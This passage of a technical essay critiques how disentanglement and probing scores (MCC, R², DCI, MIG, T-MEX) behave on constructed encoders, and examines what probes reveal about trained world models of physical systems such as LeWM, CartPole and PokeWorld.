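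- Correlation among the variables should not change the score of a fixed encoder.
- The score should be 1 if the encoder keeps every degree of freedom, and below 1 if it loses one.
- Surplus codes should not change the score if the encoder still recovers the same variables up to the same class.
- Random codes should score about 0, whatever the number of codes and samples.

Most tests used 1,000 samples of five variables, with codes computed from a formula and scores averaged over five repetitions. The tests covered the familiar scores and T-MEX, which Yao, Huang and colleagues (2025) introduced in *The Third Pillar of Causal Analysis?* to test whether each code depends only on the variables it should. No score met all four requirements.

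| Score | Correlated variables | Dropped or redundant variables | Surplus codes | Random codes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCC, Pearson or Spearman | fails | fails | fails | fails |
| R² | passes | partly | fails | passes |
| Disentanglement (D) from DCI | partly | partly | fails | partly |
| MIG | fails | fails | fails | partly |
| T-MEX | partly | fails | fails | partly |

These verdicts come from the February 2026 preprint, where the figures, text and this table sometimes disagree. The reasons for the failures are more useful than the verdicts.

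### Correlated variables

Take two standardised variables with correlation ρ, and an encoder that adds a little of each to the other:

ẑ₁ = z₁ + εz₂,
ẑ₂ = εz₁ + z₂, with ε between 0 and 1.

The covariance of z₁ with the first code is 1 + ερ, and the variance of that code is 1 + ε² + 2ερ. Therefore

corr(z₁, ẑ₁) = (1 + ερ) / √(1 + ε² + 2ερ).

By symmetry, z₂ has the same correlation with the second code. The correlation of each code with the other variable has ε + ρ in the numerator, which is never larger in absolute value than the numerator for its own variable. The best matching therefore pairs each variable with its own code, and the formula gives the MCC for these two variables. Here are the values for ε = 0.5.

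| Correlation ρ | Correlation with the matched variable (MCC) | Correlation with the other variable |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.87 | 0 |
| 0 | 0.89 | 0.45 |
| 0.5 | 0.94 | 0.76 |
| 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.95 |

The encoder is the same in every row. At ρ = 0.9 the two variables are nearly the same, so a blend of them correlates strongly with both. Even an encoder that stored z₁ in both codes and ignored z₂ would score (1 + 0.9)/2 = 0.95. An MCC of 0.99 on strongly correlated variables is therefore weak evidence that the codes separate them. In simulations by Joshi and colleagues, entangled encoders reached an MCC of 0.97.

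Yao and colleagues go further and state that a linear mixture of related variables gets the highest possible MCC of 1. The formula shows that the MCC only approaches 1 as ρ approaches 1 or −1.

Joshi and colleagues also generalise too far when they state that MCC tends to 1 for linearly entangled encoders as the correlation ρ between the variables grows. Suppose the codes are the sum and the difference of two variables, which is a 45-degree rotation apart from scale. The absolute correlation with either variable is √((1 + ρ)/2) for the sum and √((1 − ρ)/2) for the difference. The MCC is the average of the two, and it falls from 0.71 at ρ = 0 to 0.60 at ρ = 0.9. This case can arise in practice, because principal component analysis produces these codes from two standardised, correlated variables. Correlation can therefore raise or lower the MCC, depending on how the encoder mixes the variables,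 and no fixed correction would undo the effect.

MIG has the opposite problem, since it penalises encoders that give each variable its own code when the variables are correlated. The code for z₂ then also carries information about z₁, which narrows the gap. For normal variables with ρ = 0.99, that information is 1.96 nats. With 20 bins and an entropy of 2.34 nats, the gap shrinks to about 0.16 of the entropy. Joshi and colleagues observed a similar drop, from about 0.8 to 0.2.

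R² stays at 1 in these tests because a linear probe can undo a linear mixture at any correlation ρ below 1. But the requirement covers every encoder, and R² meets it only for those that a linear probe can invert. If an encoder stores only z₁, for example, a linear probe predicts z₂ with an R² of ρ², which rises from 0 to 0.81 as ρ goes from 0 to 0.9.

The disentanglement score D was close to 0 for the entangled encoders, which Joshi and colleagues call a false negative. That label is correct if the aim is affine recovery. If the aim is one variable per code, a thoroughly mixed encoder should score near 0. They apply this second aim to MCC when they call its high scores false positives, so they judge the two scores by different standards in the same experiment.

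Their measure of entanglement is also flawed. They vary the condition number of the mixing matrix (the ratio of its largest stretch to its smallest) and write that a condition number of 1 gives an encoder with one variable per code. In their construction, it gives a random rotation, which mixes all the variables. In the oscillator example, the rotated encoder has a condition number of 1, while the rescaled encoder, which mixes nothing, has a condition number of 4. D is therefore near 0 at almost every setting because all the encoders in that experiment were heavily mixed, not because D is too sensitive to slight entanglement.

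### Dropped variables

In the next test, Joshi and colleagues started with ten variables, dropped some, and gave each remaining variable its own rescaled code. Their MCC stayed at 1 even when only one variable was left, because it averages over matched pairs and a dropped variable has no pair. Dividing by the total number of variables instead would reduce that score to 0.1. This fixes the problem for independent variables, but the circuit encoder that returns T and I would then score 0.5, although it has lost no information.

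R² works well when the variables are independent. The probe perfectly predicts each variable the encoder keeps and can't predict the rest, so the average R² is the fraction of variables kept.

The preprint reports two different results for D. Its opening figure shows perfect disentanglement when nine of ten variables are dropped, and an appendix proves that D tends to 1 with unlimited data. A later figure shows D declining steadily as variables are dropped. Both results can be right, probably because D depends on how the program scales the feature importances. No code helps to predict a dropped variable, so without rescaling, all its importances are close to 0 and it has no influence on D. But many programs rescale each variable's importances to add up to 1, which gives the probe's chance importances for a dropped variable as much weight as the real importances for the others.

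Suppose an encoder keeps m of d variables, one per code, and the rescaled importances of each dropped variable spread evenly over the codes. A code's own variable then has a share m/d of that code's total importance, and each dropped variable has a share 1/d. With ten variables, D is 0.86 when the encoder keeps nine, 0.35 when it keeps five and 0 when it keeps one. An encoder that keeps one variable can therefore have a D of 1 or 0, depending on whether the implementation rescales importances, which papers seldom mention.

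### Redundant variables

An encoder that drops a variable loses no information if that variable is a function of one it keeps. Joshi and colleagues tested this by dropping z₂ when z₂ = z₁³. R² and D both stayed near 1, as they should, because the probe can compute z₂ from z₁.

Oddly, D was lower when the encoder kept both variables. Since z₁ and z₁³ put the samples in the same order, a probe built from decision trees can use either code equally well, and it may divide importance between them. If the split is even, D is 0.83 with five variables and 0.98 with twenty, which fits the observation that the dip shrinks with more variables. Joshi and colleagues add that a linear probe avoids the dip for normal variables. It does so because the first code already predicts z₁ perfectly, so the probe gives the second no weight. They instead say that z₁ and z₁³ are uncorrelated, but the correlation is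 0.77.

When the dropped variable depended on two others together, as voltage does, every score failed. R² and D fell as if the encoder had lost an independent variable. MCC stayed at 1, but it would have stayed there whichever variable the encoder dropped. Joshi and colleagues conclude that no current score can detect this kind of redundancy.

The standard example is z₃ = z₁z₂, the product of two independent variables with mean zero. The product has no linear correlation with either factor, so correlating single codes with z₃ does not reveal the connection, and a linear probe has an R² of 0. A probe that can multiply two codes would predict z₃ exactly, so the failure here comes from the probe, or from too few samples to train it, and not from R² itself. The preprint describes the probe behind R² as linear in one place and nonlinear in another, so the strength of this negative result is unclear.

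The circuit is also an easier case than the product of two centred variables, because resistance is never negative and so its average isn't zero. If current and resistance vary independently, each by about 10% around its average, their product is almost a weighted sum of the two, and a linear probe with access to T and I predicts the voltage with an R² of 0.995.

| Codes | R² for T | R² for R | R² for I | R² for V | Average |
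|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T and I | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.995 | 0.999 |
| T and R | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.62 |

Here R² does distinguish the encoder that kept both degrees of freedom from the one that lost the current, whereas MCC, averaged over matched pairs, is 1 for both.

### Surplus codes

Surplus codes can lower a score even when an encoder uses them well. Storing an angle as its sine and cosine lowered the gap scores, and it also lowers the MCC, which matches the angle with only one of the two codes. If the angle is spread evenly between −π and π, its correlation with the sine is √6/π ≈ 0.78 and its correlation with the cosine is 0, so the MCC is 0.78.

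In simulations by Joshi and colleagues, this kind of encoder had an MCC of about 0.85 with two codes per variable and 0.65 with ten. They attribute the decline to information being spread more thinly. But with more than two codes they also switched to an encoding that cuts a variable's range into intervals and activates one code for each, which may explain part of the decline. D stayed near 1 throughout because each code still encoded a single variable.

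Whether an MCC of 0.78 is too low depends on the allowed class of transformations. The definition in the paper's main text lets us select only as many codes as there are variables, which here means one. Neither the sine nor the cosine alone determines the angle, since each takes the same value at two different angles, so a score below 1 is correct under this definition. An appendix uses a looser definition, in which a function may combine several codes to recover a variable, and the low MCC is an error only under that definition. The looser definition amounts to recovery up to blocks, with one block of codes for each variable.

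Surplus codes can also inflate scores. When every code was a linear blend of all five variables, D rose from about 0.42 with 1.5 codes per variable to 0.80 with ten. This is probably because a larger set of random blends is more likely to include some that lie close to a single variable. The blend closest to a given variable typically has a correlation of about 0.75 with it among seven or eight random blends, and 0.90 among fifty. Each probe can then rely on the few codes closest to its variable, which makes the importances look well separated. The same effect raises the MCC.

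Joshi and colleagues treat this rise as a false positive. But their definition excludes the codes we don't select, and a large enough set of blends contains codes that nearly match each variable. The selected codes have therefore come closer to one variable per code, although the encoder as a whole is no less mixed than before. To detect the mixing, a score would have to include the remaining codes, as InfoM does.

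The preprint is again inconsistent about R². R² is robust to surplus codes according to the opening figure, but not according to the table. In another figure, it collapses for an encoder that adds nonlinear mixtures to a nonlinear code for each variable. A probe can always give the additional codes a weight of zero, so adding codes can't lower the best achievable R². The collapse must come from fitting the probe to a finite sample, here 800 training examples. The requirement explicitly tolerates differences that vanish with more data, so R² may meet it. The only surplus codes that left every score unchanged were rescaled copies of single variables.

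### What chance alone gives

To test the last requirement, Joshi and colleagues used random codes unrelated to the variables. With as many codes as variables and twice as many samples as codes, they report an MCC of 0.83. The MCC rose with m/n, the number of codes divided by the number of samples, and they advise against trusting MCC when this ratio exceeds about 0.1.

Their own derivation doesn't support a rule of that form. If a code and a variable are independent, their correlation in a sample of size n is approximately normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1/√n. The largest of m such values is around √(2 ln m) standard deviations from zero. When there are many more codes than variables, the matching can give nearly every variable its best code, so chance alone yields an MCC of roughly

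√(2 ln m / n).

The floor in this formula depends strongly on the number of samples but only logarithmically on the number of codes. With 4,096 codes, a common width for a layer of a language model, and 400 samples, the floor is 0.20. With ten codes and 100 samples it is 0.21, even though m/n is about 10 in the first case and 0.1 in the second. Under the proposed rule, the language model's MCC would be unusable. According to the formula, a score of 0.2 would be no better than chance, but a score of 0.8 would be far above it.

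The rule seems to come from how the experiment varied the ratio. The preprint's tabulated floors correspond to ten codes and between 100 and 10 samples, so m/n rises only because n falls. The reported scores are also well above the floors. The explanations Joshi and colleagues give, a loose approximation and the heavier tails of correlations in small samples, can't account for the difference. An MCC can't exceed the average of each variable's best correlation, which is only about 0.42 for ten random codes and 20 samples.

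One possible explanation is that the program computed MCC on a fifth of the samples. The preprint describes an 80/20 train-test split, but only for scores that need a trained probe. The last two columns here are rough estimates of the chance score for ten codes and ten normal variables.

| Samples | √(2 ln m / n) | Reported MCC | Chance, using all samples | Chance, using a fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
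| 100 | 0.21 | 0.3 | 0.16 | 0.36 |
| 50 | 0.30 | 0.5 | 0.23 | 0.5 |
| 20 | 0.48 | 0.83 | 0.36 | 0.8 |
| 10 | 0.68 | 0.95 | 0.5 | 1 |

The reported scores match the last column much more closely than the one before it. A fifth of 10 samples is only two, and a straight line can be drawn through any two points.

The ratio m/n does matter for scores that fit a weight to every code on the same data used for scoring, such as a weak MCC without a separate sample. For the ordinary MCC, Joshi and colleagues also recommend scoring random codes, keeping the numbers of codes, variables and samples the same, and reporting the result next to the real score, which is the safest course.

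Held-out R² stayed near 0 for random codes at every setting, and D rose moderately. The version of MCC based on the randomised dependence coefficient did worst, and its chance score persisted even as the sample grew. D and R² resisted noise better than MCC but often needed 500 or more samples to stabilise, whereas MCC needed only about 100 in most tests. MIG never returned a value with only 50 samples.

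### T-MEX: testing each dependence separately

Yao and colleagues designed T-MEX for variables that influence one another. The researcher first states which variables each code should depend on, as a graph with arrows from variables to codes. For every variable z_i and code ẑ_j, a statistical test then checks whether

ẑ_j is independent of z_i, given all the other variables.

If the test rejects independence, the data support an arrow from z_i to ẑ_j. T-MEX is the number of differences between the arrows found in the data and those in the stated graph, so 0 is the best score. Conditioning on the other variables solves the problem that correlation causes for MCC. A code that holds only z₁ may correlate with z₂, but it is independent of z₂ given z₁.

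In a simulation, three hidden variables influenced one another, and one code was supposed to hold only the first. Yao and colleagues compared a well-trained network, a poorly trained one, and a corrupted copy of the well-trained network whose code also contained some information about the other two variables.

| Network | T-MEX | R² for z₁ | R² for z₂ | R² for z₃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well trained | 0.12 | 0.998 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
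| Poorly trained | 1.18 | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| Corrupted | 2.00 | 0.94 | 0.54 | 0.66 |

The good code predicts z₂ and z₃ well only because they are related to z₁. The corrupted code actually contains z₂ and z₃, yet its R² for them is lower, so a reader looking for a high R² for z₁ and low R² for the others might prefer the corrupted network. T-MEX ranks the networks correctly.

In this simulation, the hidden variable z₁ influenced both a treatment and its outcome, so the code was used to adjust for z₁ when estimating the treatment's effect. Networks with a higher T-MEX gave estimates with larger errors. Yao and colleagues note that any invertible function of z₁ is good enough for this adjustment. Recovering a variable up to an invertible function is not enough when the code represents the treatment or outcome itself, because a nonlinear change of scale distorts the estimated effect.

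They also applied T-MEX to 2,400 models that detect grooming in videos of ants, as part of an experiment on the effects of exposure to a pathogen. Among models with an accuracy above 80%, those with a T-MEX of 0 gave less biased estimates of the effect than those with a T-MEX of 1 (p = 0.0047). With so many models, though, a small p-value doesn't imply a large difference.

The oscillator shows what T-MEX leaves out. Suppose that the graph assigns one code to each variable and that the tests never err.

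| Encoder | Arrows missing | Arrows too many | T-MEX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rescaled | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Cubed | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Rotated | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Twisted | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Noise | 2 | 0 | 2 |

The total is the same for an encoder that stores everything linearly and one that stores nothing, so we need to see the individual tests. The tests also detect only whether a dependence exists, so with enough data, a rotation of 1 degree scores 2, just like a rotation of 30 degrees. An encoder with the codes q² and v² scores a perfect 0, although it has lost the signs of q and v.

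Real tests do make errors. Yao and colleagues show that if an encoder matches its graph, the expected T-MEX is at most

α × (arrows absent from the graph) + (1 − β) × (arrows present in the graph),

where α is the rate of false alarms and β is the chance of detecting a real dependence. With ten variables, ten codes and the usual α of 0.05, the 90 absent arrows alone can add 4.5 to the expected score of a perfect encoder. Yao and colleagues recommend correcting for the number of tests when they all use the same sample, and they acknowledge that the result depends on which test the researcher chooses.

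In the circuit, T-MEX is 4 both for an encoder that gives every variable its own code and for noise. Temperature and resistance determine each other, and voltage and resistance determine the current. Each of the four variables is therefore fixed once we know the other three, and no code can depend on a quantity that no longer varies. As a result, the tests find no arrows except false positives.

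## What the scores show for networks that model physical systems

Unlike a constructed encoder, a trained network has no known correct score, so we have to interpret its score. Physical systems are useful for this because experimenters can set or simulate quantities such as brightness, angle, velocity and mass, and so know their true values.

### A light tunnel with five known settings

In *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System*, Gamella, Bing and Runge (2025) used a light tunnel, a real optical device with a lamp at one end and a camera that photographs the lamp through two rotating polarising filters. The ground-truth variables are the brightness of the lamp's red, green and blue LEDs and the angles θ₁ and θ₂ of the two filters. The observations are the camera's images and the readings of several light, current and angle sensors.

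Pixel brightness depends almost linearly on the three colours, and the filters dim the light by a factor proportional to cos²(θ₁ − θ₂) plus a constant, where θ₁ and θ₂ are the filters' angles. Turning both filters by the same amount doesn't change this factor, so the middle of the image shows only their relative angle. The individual angles show up in a halo of reflections around the edge. A small network trained with the true settings as labels predicted all five (three colours and two angles) from new images with an R² of 0.976, so the images contain the information needed to recover them.

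Gamella and colleagues tested three causal representation learning (CRL) methods, none of which trains on the true settings. They sampled the settings to suit each method's assumptions, then repeated each test on data from a noise-free simulator of the tunnel.

| Method | What its theory promises | Score | Tunnel | Simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive CRL | one code per variable, up to order and scale | MCC | 0.29 | 0.89 |
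| Multiview CRL | the variables that two sensors share, up to any invertible map | R², nonlinear probe | 0.70 to 0.88 for colours, about 0.4 for angles | similar |
| CITRIS | a separate group of codes for each variable | R² from the right group (average) | 0.09 | 0.12 |
| CITRIS | as above | R² from a wrong group (highest) | 0.62 | 0.64 |

Contrastive CRL compares ordinary data with data in which the experimenter has shifted one variable at a time. It also estimates which variables influence which. On the simulator, its graph of influences was nearly right in all five runs, with one missing arrow and one false one. On the real tunnel, the graphs differed from run to run.

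Random codes would have an MCC of about 0.02 on the 6,000 test images, so the 0.29 isn't pure chance. But it shows only that the codes are related to the settings, because one perfectly matched variable and four correlations of about 0.1 would give the same average. Even with the simulator's MCC of 0.89, the correlation for one of the five variables could be as low as 0.46. The settings also influenced one another, which can raise the MCC of codes that mix them.

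Gamella and colleagues blame the drop from 0.89 to 0.29 on noise, mainly from the flickering lamp and the sensors. That is plausible because the method has to detect small shifts between data sets. However, their simulator also smooths out some of the reflections in the halo, where the individual filter angles are visible, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of noise.

Multiview CRL trains a separate encoder for each sensor to extract the information the sensors share. The camera and a set of light and current sensors share information about the lamp's three colours. Nonlinear probes on the shared codes predicted red, green and blue with R² values of 0.81, 0.70 and 0.88. This was the study's one partial success, and it supports the claim that the shared codes contain most of the information about the lamp's colour, in some unknown nonlinear form. In theory, the codes should contain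 all of that information and no other information.

The codes also predicted the second filter's angle with an R² of 0.64. The filters' angles do not affect the light and current readings used in this test, so the codes from the encoder for these readings could predict the second angle only because it depends on the colours. The camera's encoder could have captured the angle directly. The reported score averages both encoders, so it does not show whether the camera's codes contained more information about the angle than the colours provide.

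The same averaging makes the angle results hard to interpret. Each angle has its own sensor that responds linearly to it, and Gamella and colleagues found that the encoders for these sensors worked while the camera's encoder failed. A perfect encoder and one no better than guessing the mean would average 0.5. The averages in their search over training settings were mostly lower, around 0.4, so in those runs either the sensor's encoder was imperfect or the camera's did worse than guessing the mean. The camera's encoder was large enough to recover the angles, because the same architecture reached 0.993 on them when trained with labels.

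CITRIS learns from a sequence in which the experimenter records which variable they reset at each step. It sorts its 16 codes into one group per variable, plus a group for the leftovers. Gamella and colleagues scored it on new states whose settings were independent, so a high R² from the wrong group can't come from dependence between the variables. The score of 0.62 therefore means that codes outside the group meant for at least one setting contained a good deal of information about it. An R² from all 16 codes would have shown how much of the failure came from bad sorting and how much from lost information.

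Two of the three methods did no better on the simulator than on the tunnel, so real-world noise can't be the main reason they failed. Gamella and colleagues suspect both that the methods' assumptions were violated and that training never found the optimum the theory describes.

### Two columns for one angle

A latent world model converts each observation into codes and predicts how an action will change them, so a planner can compare possible actions without trying them. LeWorldModel (LeWM), published by Maes and colleagues in 2026, learns from images alone. Its training penalises errors in the predicted codes and, as in LeJEPA, pushes the distribution of the codes towards independent standard normals.

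Two later papers each change one part of LeWM. *Fast LeWorldModel* (Gao and Xu, 2026) predicts the codes several steps ahead directly from a sequence of actions, whereas LeWM predicts one step at a time and feeds each prediction back in. *Sub-JEPA* (Zhao, Nie and colleagues, 2026) applies the normality term to many small projections of the codes, which constrains the codes as a whole less.

Both teams probed their encoders on PushT, a simulated task in which an agent pushes a block across a plane, and reported mean squared errors and correlations. Apart from rounding, each error equals one minus the squared correlation, which suggests that both teams standardised the variables. We can therefore convert the errors to R².

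| Model | Agent position, linear | Agent position, nonlinear | Block position, linear | Block position, nonlinear | Block angle, linear | Block angle, nonlinear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeWM | 0.95 | above 0.99 | 0.97 | above 0.99 | 0.81 | 0.98 |
| Fast LeWorldModel | 0.95 | above 0.99 | 0.97 | above 0.99 | 0.69 | 0.99 |
| Sub-JEPA | 0.95 | above 0.99 | 0.98 | above 0.99 | 0.78 | 0.98 |

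The columns nearly agree for the two positions. A weighted sum of the codes gives each position with little error, so "the network learned the block's position" is a fairly strong claim here. It does not cover what else the 192 codes contain.

The linear and nonlinear scores for the angle rank the models differently. LeWM has the best linear score, so it recovers the angle best when only affine transformations are allowed. Fast LeWorldModel has the best nonlinear score, with less than half of LeWM's remaining error, so it recovers the angle best when any transformation is allowed. The gap between the linear and nonlinear scores means that the codes determine the angle, but no weighted sum of them follows it closely.

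Part of the gap may come from the target, because the raw angle jumps in value once per full turn. As in the SAP example, even a perfect sine and cosine predict the angle with a linear R² of only 0.61 if the angles are spread evenly over the circle. Adding the sine of twice the angle raises this to 0.76, and adding the sine of three times the angle raises it to 0.83. The linear scores of 0.69 to 0.81 could therefore reflect how many of these terms the codes include, rather than how well the networks represent rotation. Using sin θ and cos θ as two separate targets would show which explanation is right.

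Zhao and colleagues also point out that rotation is nonlinear, but suggest their projections scatter the angle's structure across separate subspaces. Scattering alone can't lower a linear probe's score, because the probe reads all the codes at once and can add up the pieces. To lower the score, the projections would have to make the encoding more curved.

The lower linear score need not mean worse planning. The planner picks actions whose predicted codes end up close to the codes of the goal image. If the codes include cos θ and sin θ, the squared distance between two angles that differ by Δ is 2 − 2cos Δ, which grows steadily up to half a turn and has no jump. This encoding therefore works well for planning, even though a linear probe recovers the raw angle poorly from it. Fast LeWorldModel and LeWM both solved 96% of the PushT tasks in Gao and Xu's main comparison.

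Neither team reports a baseline from raw pixels or an untrained encoder. A nonlinear R² of 0.99 therefore shows that the encoder kept the angle, but we can't tell from it whether training made the angle easier to decode.

### Velocity, windows and a shuffled control

Velocity is a harder test because a single image doesn't show it. In *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026) examined LeWM and two older world models, DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2, on three simulated systems: a pendulum, a two-jointed arm, and CartPole, in which a moving cart must swing up a pole and balance it. They trained each model once on images and once on the true state.

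The main probe was a small neural network, scored by its average absolute error as a percentage of a control's error. In most conditions, the error was up to 7% for positions and between 3% and 22% for velocities. If the errors are distributed like the variable, an error of e corresponds to an R² of about 1 − e², so even a 22% error would correspond to an R² of about 0.95.

The control is the same kind of network, trained to predict a variable from the true state after the labels have been shuffled among the samples. Shuffling destroys the relation between the state and the variable, so the control can learn little more than the variable's average. Dividing by the control's error puts errors in degrees and in metres per second on the same scale. It also rules out the possibility that an error is small only because the variable hardly varies.

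The control rules out little else. It is the same for every model and never uses a network's codes, so it can't show whether a good score comes mostly from the probe's own learning, which Hewitt and Liang's random tags were meant to test, or what the probe would score on an untrained encoder. Its error is also too low to serve as a zero point for velocity. TD-MPC2 and LeWM had velocity errors of about 130% when they received one image at a time, which can't reveal velocity. Presumably, a probe with hundreds of uninformative codes fits accidental patterns in the training episodes more than the control does with at most six inputs. The single-image models are therefore the better null comparison for velocity.

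For LeWM trained on images, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider used a windowed probe, which receives the codes from three successive time steps. This probe can compute velocity by subtracting one position from the next, so it would recover velocity almost perfectly even from an encoder that stored only the oscillator's position. The window is a fair choice because LeWM's own predictor also uses three frames. But a high score shows only that the codes from three successive steps together determine velocity, which is a weaker result than finding velocity in the codes from a single step.

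Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider then ask whether the model's predictions follow the physics. Let F be the true step from one state to the next under action a, and F̂ the model's predicted step. They call a model faithful if h is injective and

F̂(h(z), a) = h(F(z, a)),

so that encoding and then predicting gives the same codes as letting the world move and then encoding. To measure the second condition, they start the model at the beginning of an episode, give it the recorded actions, and compare its predicted codes with the codes of the real observations some steps later. The R² between the two is the latent rollout consistency (LRC). Rotating the codes leaves it unchanged. It involves no ground-truth variables, so on its own it can't show that the codes contain the state.

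| CartPole model | Input | Velocity error | LRC after 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | true state | 2% | 95% |
| DreamerV3 | images | 10% | 64% |
| TD-MPC2 | true state | 1% | 97% |
| TD-MPC2 | three images | 11% | 30% |
| TD-MPC2 | one image | 131% | 28% |
| LeWM | true state | 1% | 100% |
| LeWM | three images | 10% | 97% |
| LeWM | one image | 130% | 79% |

With images as input, the probe's velocity error was almost the same for all three models, between 10% and 11%, but their LRC ranged from 30% to 97%. In the last row, the codes are still fairly predictable even though a probe can't find the velocity in them.

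TD-MPC2 nevertheless controlled CartPole well. Its training includes rewards, and Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider suggest that the parts of the model that choose actions may make up for its poor predictions. LeWM has no such parts, and it failed at the task with image input. The codes of TD-MPC2 trained on images contain the cart's and pole's positions and a good estimate of their velocities, in a form that a small network can read, but the scores don't show that the model learned how the cart and pole move.

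The LeWM variant trained on true CartPole states solved the task and had an LRC of 99.9% even after 30 steps. The claim in the paper's abstract that none of the models solves its task by faithfully modelling the dynamics is therefore too broad, though it fits the models trained on images.

### Mass, drag and stiffness

Some physical quantities never appear in any image and show only in how things move. Tan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *What Can Latent World Models Know?*, built a simulation called PokeWorld in which a robot finger pushes an object. From one episode to the next, the object's mass m, drag γ and stiffness k change, but its appearance doesn't. Its velocity v follows

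m dv/dt = k d^(3/2) n − γmv + (force from the walls),

where d is how far the finger presses into the object and n is the direction of the contact. Mass determines how much speed a push adds. A freely gliding object slows down as e^(−γt), whatever its mass. Stiffness mainly changes how high and how short the peak of the contact force is.

Tan and colleagues trained world models that all received images and predicted their own future codes. Some also received touch and the finger's position and velocity, some also predicted these signals, and some did both. The probes then estimated log m, γ and log k from each model's internal state after 16 steps that included contact.

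| Additional inputs | Additional targets | Probe | Mass | Drag | Stiffness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | none | linear | 0.13 | 0.07 | −0.03 |
| none | none | nonlinear | 0.00 | −0.01 | 0.00 |
| touch and finger | none | linear | 0.21 | 0.14 | −0.01 |
| touch and finger | none | nonlinear | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| none | touch | linear | 0.25 | 0.12 | 0.43 |
| none | touch | nonlinear | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.42 |
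| touch and finger | touch and finger | linear | 0.29 | 0.12 | 0.50 |
| touch and finger | touch and finger | nonlinear | 0.26 | 0.05 | 0.50 |

In a model that only sees and predicts images, the linear probe found a little information about mass and drag, but the nonlinear probe found nothing about any of the three quantities. The nonlinear probe is a neural network that can represent every function the linear probe can, so it must have missed this information, probably because Tan and colleagues stopped its training early to avoid overfitting. They write that the nonlinear probes reproduce the linear results, which is true of stiffness but not of the weaker signals.

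The stiffness column shows that stiffness became readable when a model had to predict touch, even for a model that never received touch as input. Receiving touch without having to predict it was not enough. Tan and colleagues explain this by the squared-error loss. The best prediction under this loss is the average outcome given the information available to the model, so storing a quantity reduces the loss only if the quantity shifts that average. Stiffness hardly affects where the object goes but strongly affects the force peak. When they gradually reduced the weight of contact moments in the touch loss, the R² for stiffness fell from 0.49 to 0.31, 0.10 and finally 0.

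Tan and colleagues trained a separate recurrent network directly on the sensor data to check whether low scores were due to the world model. With all the sensors, this network scored 0.71 for mass, 0.41 for drag and 0.78 for stiffness. A linear probe on the best world model above therefore recovered well under half of the recoverable variation in mass and drag, and about two thirds of it in stiffness. For that model, "the network learned stiffness" means that a weighted sum of its activations explains half the variance of log k in episodes with contact.

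Images and the finger's commands together contain information about stiffness. The model that received only these inputs, and had to predict touch, scored 0.43 for stiffness. Its codes are a function of the inputs, so by the data-processing inequality the inputs must contain at least as much information about stiffness as the codes do. The separate network scored −0.03 with vision and commands alone, probably because Tan and colleagues gave it only the object's path, extracted from the images. The images also show the finger, and so how deep it presses for a given push. Tan and colleagues warn that the separate network's score, which they use as a reference, is not an upper limit.

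They repeated the comparison on recordings of real robot arms, with force as the variable. The R² values for tasks held out of training were as follows.

| Model | Force now | Force 0.4 seconds later |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained, receives force | 0.91 | 0.38 |
| Receives force, predicts only its own codes | −0.16 | −0.10 |
| Receives and predicts force | 0.88 | 0.47 |

The untrained network in the first row already passes the force reading through to its codes, and training can at best preserve it, so the score of 0.88 should not be credited to training. Training on the codes alone made the force unreadable. Only the forecast improved on the untrained network, and its score of 0.47 is about the same as the 0.46 of a network trained directly on the raw sensor history. These results justify claiming only that training with a force target preserved the present force reading and taught the model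 something about the coming force.

### How strong should the probe be?

Given these results, researchers could reasonably disagree about which probe to trust. A linear probe on a frozen network can compute little itself, so a high score is evidence about the network's codes. The LeJEPA theorem also gives a theoretical reason to expect linear storage in models such as LeWM, but it covers only normally distributed variables that change at equal rates, which excludes an angle that runs around a circle. In PokeWorld, the linear probe was the more sensitive one.

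The argument for nonlinear probes comes from variables such as the block's angle, which every PushT model stored but no linear probe read well. A separate experiment shows that a planner can also use nonlinear information. LeWM's standard planner measures the distance between codes. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider tried a second planner that uses a decoder, a small neural network trained on ground-truth states, to convert the predicted codes into a physical state, and then measures how far that state is from the goal. This second planner earned higher rewards, so they used it throughout. Its success therefore depends on the decoder and its ground-truth labels as well as on the world model.

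Their experiments also show that a nonlinear probe can give nearly the same high score to a model that solves its task and one that fails. They scrambled the true CartPole state with an invertible network before giving it to LeWM, so no information was lost. With one layer of scrambling, the probe's position error was about 0.5% and the model solved the task. With two layers, the error was a little over 1.5% and the model failed. By the rough conversion above, both errors correspond to an R² above 0.999, which would be reported as 1.00 if rounded to two decimals.

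The choice of probe depends on the claim. Claiming that training gave position or angle a simple form requires the linear score, with a target that suits the variable. A nonlinear probe's failure counts as evidence of a lost quantity only if the probe could have recovered that quantity, and the PokeWorld probes don't meet this standard for mass and drag. Neither linear nor nonlinear probes can show whether the network itself uses the quantity.

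### Decoded, but also used?

Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider illustrate the difference without training a model. They had a planner control CartPole using the true equations of motion and added increasing noise to its predictions. The codes were the true state itself, so linear and nonlinear probes both scored a perfect 1 at every noise level, but the rewards fell as the noise increased.

Tan and colleagues directly measured whether a model uses a hidden quantity by comparing how much its forecasts and the simulator's outcomes change with that quantity. For mass, for example, they regressed the forecast on mass, holding the current state and the other hidden quantities fixed, and did the same for the simulator's outcome. The forecast's slope divided by the outcome's slope is 1 if the forecast changes with mass as much as the outcome does, 0 if it doesn't change with mass, and negative if it changes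 in the opposite direction.

For drag, how well a linear probe could read the variable did not match how well the model's forecasts reflected it. For the model that received and predicted all the sensors, the probe recovered little about drag from episodes with contact, and on free glides it fell well short of what the sensors allow. Yet the model's forecasts of how far a gliding object would travel had a slope ratio of 1.04. A second model was trained with extra targets designed to make each quantity linearly readable. The probe read drag from this model almost perfectly on the same glides, but the model forecast that the object would glide further when drag was higher.

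A short calculation suggests how a model can use drag while hiding it from a linear probe. An object with speed v travels a distance

v(1 − e^(−γT))/γ

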